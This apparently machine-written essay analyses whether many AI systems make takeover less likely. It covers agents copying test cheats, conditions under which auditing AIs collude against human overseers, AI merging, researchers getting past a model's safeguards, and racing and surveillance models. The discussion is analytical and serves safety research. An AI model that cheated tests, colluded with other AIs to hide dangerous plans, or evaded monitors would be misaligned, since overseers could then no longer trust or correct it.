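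It is less clear how long the habit lasts. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

This is a long way from a takeover. The agents were copying a shortcut for passing a test, with no shared long-term plan and no attempt to gain power over people. About four-fifths of them ran the same model, so the study mostly measured how behaviour spreads between copies. In most experiments, Vaid supplied the first cheat. Still, the study shows that forbidden behaviour can spread through a group of AIs without any agreement between them, which would make it harder to rely on the others if one system went wrong.

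### Drexler's case that collusion can fail

AIs have already acted together without permission in at least one serious case. According to Tieman and Markou, hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity during the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and few refused. Some people conclude that advanced AIs could never check each other because they would all take the same side.

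The engineer Eric Drexler disagrees in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argues that collusion depends on conditions that people can control:

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| The plan works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins the plan |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposing goals |
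| Any two systems can communicate | Information flows only through a few channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can barely observe |
| Every system knows these conditions hold | Systems lack shared knowledge of their situation |

In the arrangement Drexler favours, several AIs compete to propose plans and others compete to find problems with them. People choose a plan, specialised AIs carry out its steps, and other AIs monitor the work and report to people. Each AI receives only the information its task requires, and developers can use fixed models that do not remember earlier cases. Drexler points out that these choices also improve the work, so developers have reasons besides safety to make them.

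A small calculation shows how this could make collusion a losing strategy. Suppose an auditing AI can report a dangerous plan and receive a reward R, or stay silent and receive a prize B if every other auditor stays silent too. Let q be the probability that all the others do. Silence pays only if

q × B > R.

Suppose there are ten other auditors and each independently stays silent with probability 80%. The chance q that all ten stay silent is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the prize would have to be more than nine times the reward to make silence worthwhile. But if half the time all ten make the same choice because they think alike, q rises to about 45%, and a prize just over twice the reward is enough. An AI that cared enormously about a successful takeover might stay silent in both cases, because people could not offer a large enough reward. Drexler's approach would then depend on making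 q extremely small.

Shared flaws limit this approach just as they limit a majority vote. Suppose one aligned system out of five were enough to expose and stop a takeover. If each system had an independent 10% chance of being misaligned, the risk that all five were misaligned would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If half the time a common cause determined whether the five were all aligned or all misaligned, the risk would still be about 5%, because a shared flaw could leave no aligned system to raise the alarm.

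Drexler's proposal also fits some uses of AI better than others. He designed it mainly for systems that answer questions and assess plans, where developers can control what each system sees. If a few companies each ran huge numbers of copies that remembered past dealings and communicated freely, most of the conditions in the left-hand column would apply.

The conditions that help AIs form a coalition against a takeover also make it easier for them to collude against people. Keeping the systems apart makes both less likely. In Drexler's arrangement, the AIs report to people, who would have to organise resistance themselves and do so quickly enough to stop the takeover.

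### Coordinating without communicating

Restricting communication would not prevent every kind of coordination. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the main clock without having arranged it, because each expects the other to think of it. Similar AIs could do the same more reliably. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, so two answers picked at random would both make that comparison about 65% of the time, although nobody had asked the models to match. AIs can also react to what others have visibly done, as the agents in Vaid's networks did when they copied their neighbours' code.

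However, agreeing on an obvious metaphor is much easier than carrying out a joint deception. The AIs would all have to hide the same thing, give consistent accounts and act at the right moment, and one wrong guess about what the others will do could reveal the plan. Drexler's proposals to limit shared knowledge and rely on one-off decisions would make such guesses harder. The proposals' success depends heavily on how different the AIs are, and the measurements of shared mistakes suggest that buying models from several companies does not make them different enough.

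Giving AIs different roles might supply some of the missing variety. In the prediction-market experiment, agents told to bet against the truth made errors that were negatively correlated with those of honest agents. This shows that instructions can make AIs behave differently when the AIs follow them, but an AI with hidden goals might only appear to accept its role.

### When separate AIs merge

AIs might also merge. Two of them could combine their parameters, or build a successor that pursued a weighted mixture of their goals.

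AI systems could have a strong reason to merge. Suppose two equally strong AIs want the same resources and expect a war to destroy 30% of those resources. If each has an even chance of winning the rest, each would get 35% of the original total on average. A merged AI that weighted both sets of goals equally could devote 50% to each. Merging would also remove the danger of later betrayal, because neither AI would remain as a separate agent that could cheat the other.

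In the threshold model, if three of the five equal systems merged, the new system would have 60% of all power, and the remaining two could not stop it. If each of the three had a 10% chance of being misaligned, there would be about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) that at least one was. The merged system would then have some goals that people did not want. Those goals might have little influence if the other two systems in the merger were aligned, but people would have no other power strong enough to correct the result.

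Drexler's safeguards would make it difficult for AI systems to merge while people controlled the systems' parameters, because a fixed model with few communication channels cannot combine itself with another. These safeguards would protect much less against AIs that could train themselves or design their successors. Companies could also reduce the number of independent systems by buying a competitor or replacing their own model with a competitor's, even if customers still saw the same number of brands.

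## The danger of spreading capabilities when one attacker is enough

In the threshold model, misaligned systems can take over only if they hold more than half of all power. This is a reasonable assumption for a struggle over data centres and factories, which the larger side will usually win, but not for an engineered virus, which a single AI could release, causing irreparable harm even if every other AI opposed it. If one attacker is enough, each additional system increases the risk.

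### How the arithmetic reverses

Take the same five systems, each misaligned with an independent probability of 10%. The chance that all five are aligned is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one is misaligned. For n systems, each bad with probability p, the chance of at least one bad system is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Number of systems | Risk if a takeover needs a majority | Risk if one bad system is enough |
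|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 41% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 69% |

To keep the total risk at 10% when one bad system is enough, the developers of five systems would have to reduce each system's risk to about 2%, and the developers of eleven systems would have to reduce it to about 1%.

The formula also applies to people. An AI that obeys its user gives no protection against a user who wants to kill millions. Suppose one person in a million would use a weapon that could destroy civilisation. If 1,000 people had the weapon, the chance that at least one would use it would be 0.1%. With a million people it would be 63%, and with ten million almost 100%.

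The person who acts does not have to be malicious either. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when many people with the same good aims can each take a risky step alone. Their judgements differ, so with enough of them someone will wrongly decide that the step is worth taking. In the late 1970s, for example, the American magazine *The Progressive* decided to publish secrets about the hydrogen bomb, despite a legal challenge from the US Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that secrecy itself helped to keep production of such weapons going.

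### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the systems' flaws are unrelated. Shared flaws make a majority less reliable, but they lower the risk when one attacker is enough, because bad systems then tend to occur together. If a common cause makes all five systems good or bad together half the time, the chance that at least one is bad falls from 41% to about 25%. Making AI systems less alike therefore protects against takeovers that need a majority, but makes it more likely that at least one system is bad.

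The formula also counts every bad system as a successful attack. Let s be the chance that a bad system attacks and succeeds. The risk becomes

1 − (1 − p × s)ⁿ.

With five systems and p at 10%, the risk falls back to 10% when s is about 21%. So if the defenders could stop roughly four attacks in five, five systems would be no more dangerous than a single system that nobody could oppose. If they could stop 99 in 100, the risk would be about 0.5%. The value of s depends on the offence–defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. Much of the disagreement about spreading powerful AI is about this balance.

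The value of p can also change. A race between more developers might make each less careful, while more outside scrutiny might make their systems safer. Weapons that can't destroy civilisation in one use are also dangerous if enough people use them. One person in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide, and if each of them destroyed a city, the total damage would be devastating.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

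Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back after drawing it.

His main example is an alternative history in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states had nuclear weapons when he wrote. In his scenario, the first physicists to discover the method might keep quiet, but others would rediscover it. If a government closed its physics departments, the expelled students would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. Eventually, hundreds of people might each destroy a city out of hatred, delusion,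 greed or curiosity.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing serious crimes, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

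Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Kind | How devastation happens | Example | What might contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Homemade nuclear bombs | Policing that stops attacks in advance, in every country |
| Type 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the victim could not answer | Global governance |
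| Type 2b | Many people each gain from an act that does slight harm | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, sometimes with closer policing |
| Type 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that its users overlook | A physics experiment that destroys the earth | More caution, if nobody else rushes ahead |

AI could create several of these vulnerabilities at once. An AI that designed weapons for anyone who asked would create a Type 1 vulnerability. Bostrom classes a race to build superintelligence as Type 2a. The leading developer in such a race might have to launch its AI before it was safe or lose its lead to someone more reckless. The race could be dangerous even if no developer were a fanatic, and adding developers could make it worse.

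### Policing and global governance

Bostrom sees little hope in stopping technological progress altogether, and thinks that doing so would itself be a catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but this is not enough if attacking remains easier than defending.

Changing people's motives would also do little about Type 1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would need one such person or thousands to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000, which spans four powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers lowers it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, so it would prevent the devastation in about 7.5% of cases.

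That leaves much stronger policing and global governance. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output. The system might even pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

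This kind of policing would not prevent war between the states that ran it, and might make such a war more destructive. Bostrom therefore thinks general protection would also need a global authority able to settle the most dangerous disputes and compel every state to police its own territory. One superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would be enough for this narrow purpose, and that arrangement would be close to a singleton.

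He does not conclude that the world should build all this. A surveillance system could help a despotic regime survive a rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He suggests designing the system so that several independent groups must agree before anyone can use it. But he warns against waiting for a clear danger, because the system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond.

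The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend, whether for guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that extreme and unlikely cases make a poor basis for policy. A sudden discovery could still break with past trends, as Bostrom's urn is meant to illustrate. But without a trend it is harder to justify accepting the known dangers of mass surveillance now.

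### Why AI might prevent a stable balance

The 2026 essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* makes a similar case about AI. It compares powerful AI to "a gun that can turn into a nuke". Ordinary guns give each owner a small, fixed amount of power, so many owners can hold one another in check. An AI that can invent weapons and build better AI gives its owner growing power, and no owner can be sure what the others will have next month.

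On this view, a balance between many such AIs would never be stable. Whoever first used a new weapon or a much better AI might win outright, so cautious owners would lose to aggressive ones. The threat of mutual destruction might keep the peace for a while, but eventually someone would break the agreement or make a mistake. Defenders would also have to prepare for every kind of attack, including viruses tailored to particular people, tiny assassin drones and hackers who set off existing nuclear weapons.

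Stopping people from building these weapons would require finding out who was trying to build them. As computing and manufacturing became more efficient, a dangerous project could fit into a smaller building, or be hidden underground or in space. Inspectors would have to watch more places in more detail, until they were watching almost everything. Whoever ran the surveillance would then have the concentrated power that spreading AI was supposed to prevent. The same problem would arise if a few trusted actors kept stronger AI to protect everyone else, since they could also use it to attack.

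The essay therefore favours having very few people control the first such AI, partly on the grounds that most rulers would behave better once their power was secure. It acknowledges that this is dangerous and says a slowdown would be better. The argument covers only AI that can create superweapons or rapidly improve itself, and the essay says wide access to today's open-weight models is probably beneficial. It also mentions sharing control of the surveillance as a possible alternative, using encryption and publicly checked AIs to reveal only what security requires.

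The argument for total surveillance is strong only if dangerous projects become small and easy to hide. If a superweapon still needed a huge data centre or a rare machine, inspectors could watch a few sites and leave most people alone. Even without those bottlenecks, it follows only that spreading the most dangerous capabilities is unstable, not that one ruler would be safe.

### What happened to Fable

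The same essay cites a government shutdown of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, as evidence that governments will not let the most capable AI spread widely. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a more complicated history. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model that had fewer safeguards and was meant for a small group of computer security partners. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

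The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then tested eight older and weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Restricting one model does little to stop an attacker who can get the same help from eight others.

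The episode does show how quickly a government can cut off access to a model that a company runs on its own computers. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. But Fable was unavailable for less than three weeks. It returned worldwide with stricter safeguards, while access to Mythos remained limited. This is weak evidence that wide access to leading AI is impossible, and somewhat better evidence that governments will want a say in who gets the most dangerous abilities first.

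### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin agrees that where attacking is easy, spreading power leaves a constant danger of catastrophe, or of someone seizing permanent control by offering protection. His answer, defensive acceleration (d/acc), is meant to make defence easier without relying on a central authority.

Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) argues that freedom depends on defence. Switzerland could leave much of its power to local governments partly because mountains made it hard to invade. The people of the Eurasian steppes had no such barrier, and he describes their history as the opposite of a political utopia. Technology could provide some of the protection that mountains do. For example, better computer security would reduce the need to invade people's privacy to catch hackers, and faster vaccines would reduce the pressure to punish people for spreading disease.

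He sorts defensive technologies into four groups:

- Physical defence includes supplies and communications that keep working when long supply chains fail. Buterin expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from such failures, so he values this more than missile defences.
- Biological defence includes cleaner indoor air, early detection of new diseases, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make.
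- Cyber defence covers attacks where people can easily agree who the attacker is. It includes secure hardware and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software does what it should.
- Information defence deals with deception and manipulation, where people may disagree about who is attacking whom. Examples include Community Notes, in which users add corrections to social media posts, and prediction markets.

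Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) matches these defences to ways an AI might take over. It might hack people's computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other. Cyber, biological and information defence would each make one of these harder, whichever AI was attacking and whatever its goals. In the formula, they would reduce s instead of p or n. That is why Buterin thinks they could let people spread power more safely, without having to assume that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

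Buterin also distrusts central authorities, because they can be the source of the danger. He gives the example of the World Health Organization, which was slow to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. He expects militaries to be the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, and he expects governments to exempt them from any safety rules. Attempts to halt progress everywhere would favour whoever cheated most successfully.

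The objection Buterin found most persuasive was that superintelligence may be only a few years away, which would leave no time for decades of work on better defences. His first response is legal liability for the harm AI causes. He would consider extending it beyond users and companies to the owners of poorly secured equipment that an AI takes over during an attack, which would give everyone a reason to improve their security.

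If that were not enough, Buterin would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all signed an approval each week. Any one of the three could therefore stop nearly all large-scale AI, which would centralise a lot of power even though the plan is meant to avoid that. But the approval would cover all the chips or none, so the bodies could not favour one user over another, and a government could not quietly exempt its own army. He describes both measures as temporary, because something that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

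A sudden leap in ability would also defeat the plan. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Buterin described a worst case in which someone discovers a "magic leap", uses it to find all the other improvements first, and takes over everything. Defences developed against earlier AI might then be useless.

Bostrom and Buterin share the idea of developing protective technology first, but they disagree about how far it could go. Bostrom thinks some attacks, possibly including nuclear ones, may remain easier than defence however advanced technology becomes. If he is right about even one kind of attack, strong defences elsewhere would not make up for it, because an attacker can choose the weak spot. If an AI tried ten independent attacks and defenders had a 95% chance of blocking each, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

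### Where defence can keep pace

Computer security is one of the better examples for Buterin's view. AI that finds a flaw in a program can help an attacker exploit it, but it can also help the program's owner fix it, and the owner can send the fix to every computer running the program. In June 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. To give defenders a head start, it gave the model to partners working on defence and blocked many of the same abilities in Fable.

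Giving defenders a head start with the best tools has drawbacks. The safeguard that Anthropic added after the Amazon report blocked that method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Many ordinary users who wanted to check their own code for flaws would have to use a weaker model. The policy also requires someone to decide who counts as a defender.

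A more serious test came in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, not in a particular program, and had always been there. The companies had already told the US government. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

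In one respect this is the situation supporters of d/acc hope for, because a defence existed before the public learned of the problem. Newer cryptographic standards, originally designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics without these weaknesses. The companies also saw no immediate threat. But everyone still has to switch to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems in several years, but brought the deadline forward to the first half of 2027. Organisations with older equipment and fewer engineers may take much longer.

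Secrecy can protect them only until someone else makes the same discovery. As the statement notes, American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and two companies had already found weaknesses independently. Suppose ten other groups each had a 2% chance per month of finding them. The chance that at least one would succeed is 45% within three months and 70% within six. With these invented numbers, halving the time needed to replace the old cryptography would help a great deal, but the secret would be very unlikely to last for years.

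Withholding the methods also concentrates knowledge. Outside researchers cannot fully judge how serious the weaknesses are, and the public has to rely on two companies and a government that share an interest in being trusted. Publishing the methods now would remove that problem but let attackers use them before most organisations had switched. For weaknesses like these, it makes sense to spread the fix as widely as possible before publishing the methods. This is compatible with decentralisation, provided the secrecy ends when the repair is done.

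Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks because defenders can't protect eight billion people with a software update. A pathogen can spread before anyone detects it, and its makers may never be identified. In 2023, Buterin noted that a person could already design a genetic sequence, order it from a laboratory and receive it within five days. In Bostrom's most worrying biological example, five moderately skilled people working for a year could make a weapon that could kill billions in a single release. He thinks such a weapon would probably destroy civilisation within a few years if the world stayed as it is.

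Even so, some biological defences work without knowing who the attacker is or which virus they will use. Suppose each person infected with a new disease would normally infect three others, and better ventilation and air filters halved this to 1.5. If 60% of people then took precautions that cut their share of the remaining spread by two-thirds, the number would fall to 0.9. The outbreak would shrink even if the other 40% refused to take precautions, so nobody would have to be forced. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 ending in roughly this way, with portable air testers to warn people when to wear masks.

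This would not be enough against every pathogen. If each infected person initially infected ten others, the same measures would reduce that only to three, and the outbreak would keep growing. Air filters would also do nothing against a disease that spread through food or one that destroyed crops.

For such cases, Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that people would not need their own synthesis machines. This would concentrate control over one type of equipment without putting everyone under surveillance, but it would stop working once people could easily build the machines themselves.

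## The cost of keeping power spread out

Better defences would make it safer for many people to hold powerful AI, but they would not stop one company or country from pulling ahead of the rest. Where size brings advantages, the leader tends to grow faster than its followers. To keep power divided, society then has to give up some of the savings that come with size or keep helping the followers to catch up.

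### How a small lead grows

Buterin's essay *Balance of power* (December 2025) illustrates economies of scale, the advantages that come with size, with a simple example. An actor with twice its rival's resources makes slightly more than twice the progress, say 2.02 times as much. The example doesn't settle what happens after that. On one reading, each period's progress becomes the next period's resources, and a larger lead brings a larger advantage. If r is the ratio between the two actors' resources, it becomes

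r^1.0144

in each period, because 2^1.0144 is 2.02. A lead of 2 then grows to about 4 after 50 periods, 18 after 100 and 370 after 150.

Other readings of the example give much slower growth. If the ratio grew from 2 by a steady 1% each period, it would reach only 5.4 after 100 periods. If a period's progress added 10% to what the smaller actor already had, the ratio would rise to only about 2.002 in the first period. The example is therefore more reliable on the direction of change than on its speed.

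A little copying can also stop such a lead from growing. Suppose that followers copy enough from the leader to cancel a fraction d of the exponent, so that r becomes r^(1.0144 × (1 − d)) each period. The lead shrinks whenever d is above about 1.4%. If d is 3%, a lead of 2 falls to about 1.4 after 50 periods. A modest change in either the leader's advantage or the amount of copying could therefore determine whether power concentrates.

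Buterin names two forces that have long slowed the concentration of power. The first is diseconomies of scale, the drawbacks of size, such as the coordination problems that Millidge thinks limited ancient empires. The second is diffusion. Employees take ideas with them when they change jobs, rivals take products apart to see how they work, and poorer countries learn from richer ones through trade.

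AI makes it harder to keep power spread out. Copies of one model are easier to coordinate than people, and a company can sell the use of its model without letting customers inspect or change it. Someone who bought a steam engine could take it apart, but a ChatGPT subscriber receives only answers. Other developers can train models on those answers, but the answers reveal much less than the model itself would.

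### If AI can gather local knowledge

In a classic 1945 argument for decentralisation, the economist Friedrich Hayek said that no central planner could run an economy efficiently, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among many people. A shopkeeper knows what regular customers like, and a shipper knows which ships will sail half empty. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words or soon goes out of date, so Hayek concluded that the people who have it should make the decisions.

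In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens if AI can collect local knowledge. They model a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. Whoever owns a café has more reason to invest effort in it. If only the manager can know the neighbourhood's tastes, she should own the café, because headquarters could not use it well without her.

The result can change once AI turns her knowledge into data that headquarters can copy. Let λ be the number of times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters runs the cafés together, and α the share of her contribution that she could still realise alone. Central ownership is then sure to be more efficient if

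λ > 1 + 3α.

With α at 0.2, coordination would have to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

Headquarters must also be able to process everything it collects. With N cafés, of which headquarters can handle K, the condition becomes

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and the same α, coordination has to make effort 4.8 times as valuable if headquarters can handle only 25 of them. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, about 1.2 times is enough.

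Retailing became more centralised long before modern AI. In the 1980s, a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies' headquarters set when each shop should mix dough, which cookies it should favour and when it should hand out free samples. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of US retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Computers explain only part of this decline, because much else changed in those 35 years, and shops may be a poor guide to governments or AI developers.

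Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why some decisions might stay local. AI may handle rare situations badly, distant controllers react more slowly, and laws can require a human decision. Good AI could also spread knowledge, so that a café owner might match the expertise of a large chain. They still expect decisions that depend heavily on one another to be centralised. If they are right, rulers and companies lose a practical reason for sharing power.

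### What the leaders spend and how far behind the others are

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, which favours developers with many customers. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated that the hardware and energy cost of leading models' final training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. More recent growth looks slightly slower. According to a chart by Poleg in *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, which works out at about a doubling every year.

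The final training run is only part of what developers spend. The research organisation Epoch AI examined company accounts and found that developers use most of their research computing power on other work, such as experiments. They also pay to run their models for customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A data centre that draws one gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion to build.

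Ownership of AI chips is already concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from such companies, so even the leading developers depend on a few suppliers.

The use of AI computing power is less concentrated than its ownership, at least for now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. If those two quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, a combined share of 20% would grow to about 80% within five years. This is an illustration, and the two companies might well run short of chips or money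 first.

The lag of open-weight models gives a rough measure of diffusion:

| Comparison | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| The same in cyber abilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months |

The figures come from several Epoch AI analyses. The cyber figure uses a different test from the first two, so the table doesn't show that the lag has doubled. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar range of four to seven months from Britain's AI Security Institute. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that the newest open models could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's products successful.

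So diffusion is still quick for released models. But a developer can have a model only four months behind the best and still lack the means to build the next one. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, although they make most of the strongest open-weight models. Comparisons of released models also leave out any models the leading companies keep for their own research. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI began to improve itself very fast.

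### Paying for the same thing several times

Suppose five companies each spend $500 million training similar models. A single company could train one model and save $2 billion, or use all the chips to train a larger one. This duplication can persist because it is profitable. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that if sales bring in more than twice the cost of training, a second developer can take half of the market and still make money. Some of the extra spending is useful, since competitors lower prices and try different ideas.

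Competing AI companies can share only some of their safety work. If one publishes a better way to detect deception, its rivals can easily adopt it, but each still has to test its own models, because a good result for one model is weak evidence about another. Experienced researchers are also scarce. If five companies had 40 safety researchers each, none could staff a project that needed 100 people, while a single developer with all 200 could. However, that developer might give all its systems the same undetected flaw.

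Having more developers also gives thieves more places to steal a model from. If each of five companies had a 5% chance per year of having its best model stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 23%. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to spend on each. Forethought is unsure how much this would help, because such a valuable target would attract more determined attackers, perhaps before its defences were ready. A very large project would also have many employees and buildings to protect. Governments could instead require every company to have strong security, or provide it themselves.

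Theft of AI models is harmful, but it also helps developers who are behind to keep up. Stronger secrecy keeps dangerous abilities from more people but removes this way of spreading knowledge. A government that wants both to protect models and to preserve competition therefore has to find another.

### A model of racing

Competitors may also take risks to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

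A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose that they all choose the same s, and one considers lowering it by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε / μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But it has a 1 / n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The team has no reason to change s when the gain and the loss are equal:

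s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n).

The risk of disaster is 1 − μ / (e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n. With μ at 1 and e at 0.5, two teams would take full precautions, while five would run a 60% risk. Enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) enter the formula only as a product, so halving either reduces the risk by the same amount.

Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Here are the results when e is 0.5:

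| What each team knows | μ | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 5 | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 5 | 10% | 22% |

When μ is 1, dropping all precautions gains a team as much as the largest possible difference in capability. When μ is 5, capability matters much more and dropping precautions gains relatively little, so the risks are lower. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but five teams are safer than two if capability matters enough and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

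Knowing how close rivals are can be dangerous, because a team that is only narrowly ahead has a reason to hurry. This is a problem for supporters of openness, since outside scrutiny that reveals flaws may also reveal who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were always safest when nobody knew anyone's capability. Real companies, however, publish test scores and can hardly avoid learning how they compare.

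The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has only one race and one winner, and leaves out government, customers and negotiation. In the model, a team that takes every precaution is also certain to succeed, so a team without rivals would choose complete safety, but a real monopolist might be careless, overconfident or unable to align its AI.

### One project or several

Forethought, a research organisation, considered what would happen if Western countries combined their efforts to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do what people can) in a single project. It accepts that this would reduce racing between Western companies. But teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety. Rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem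 responsible, and customers may choose the safer product if they can identify it.

Combining Western AI projects into one could make the race with China better or worse. With all Western chips in one project, the United States could have a longer lead and more time to slow down when the technology became dangerous. But China might respond with its own combined project, try harder to steal the American project's work, or blockade Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project, and politicians who had justified it as a way to beat China might find it hard to support a pause.

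The strongest objection to a single project is the power it would hold. Customers could not turn to a competitor, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice if someone had given the AI a secret loyalty. The project would also work more closely with the government, so each would be less able to check the other. Its founders could write rules to limit it, but Forethought doubts that the rules would hold once the project became extremely powerful. Separate companies have to sell good services to survive, but a monopoly could stop selling them if it changed its policy.

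Forethought tentatively concludes that combining the projects would probably do more harm than good. It stresses how uncertain this is, and says the number of projects matters less than how well either arrangement is run.

This is compatible with the racing model, which covers the risk of disaster but not what the winner does with a working AI. Suppose a merger cut the risk of AI takeover from 10% to 7% but raised the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 6%. If both outcomes were equally bad, the merger would make things slightly worse. If it instead cut the takeover risk to 4%, the merger would be worthwhile. Forethought puts the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, so it expects less benefit from a merger than someone who thinks that takeover is likely. Its case also depends on governments being able to regulate several companies well, which it admits is difficult in such a new field.

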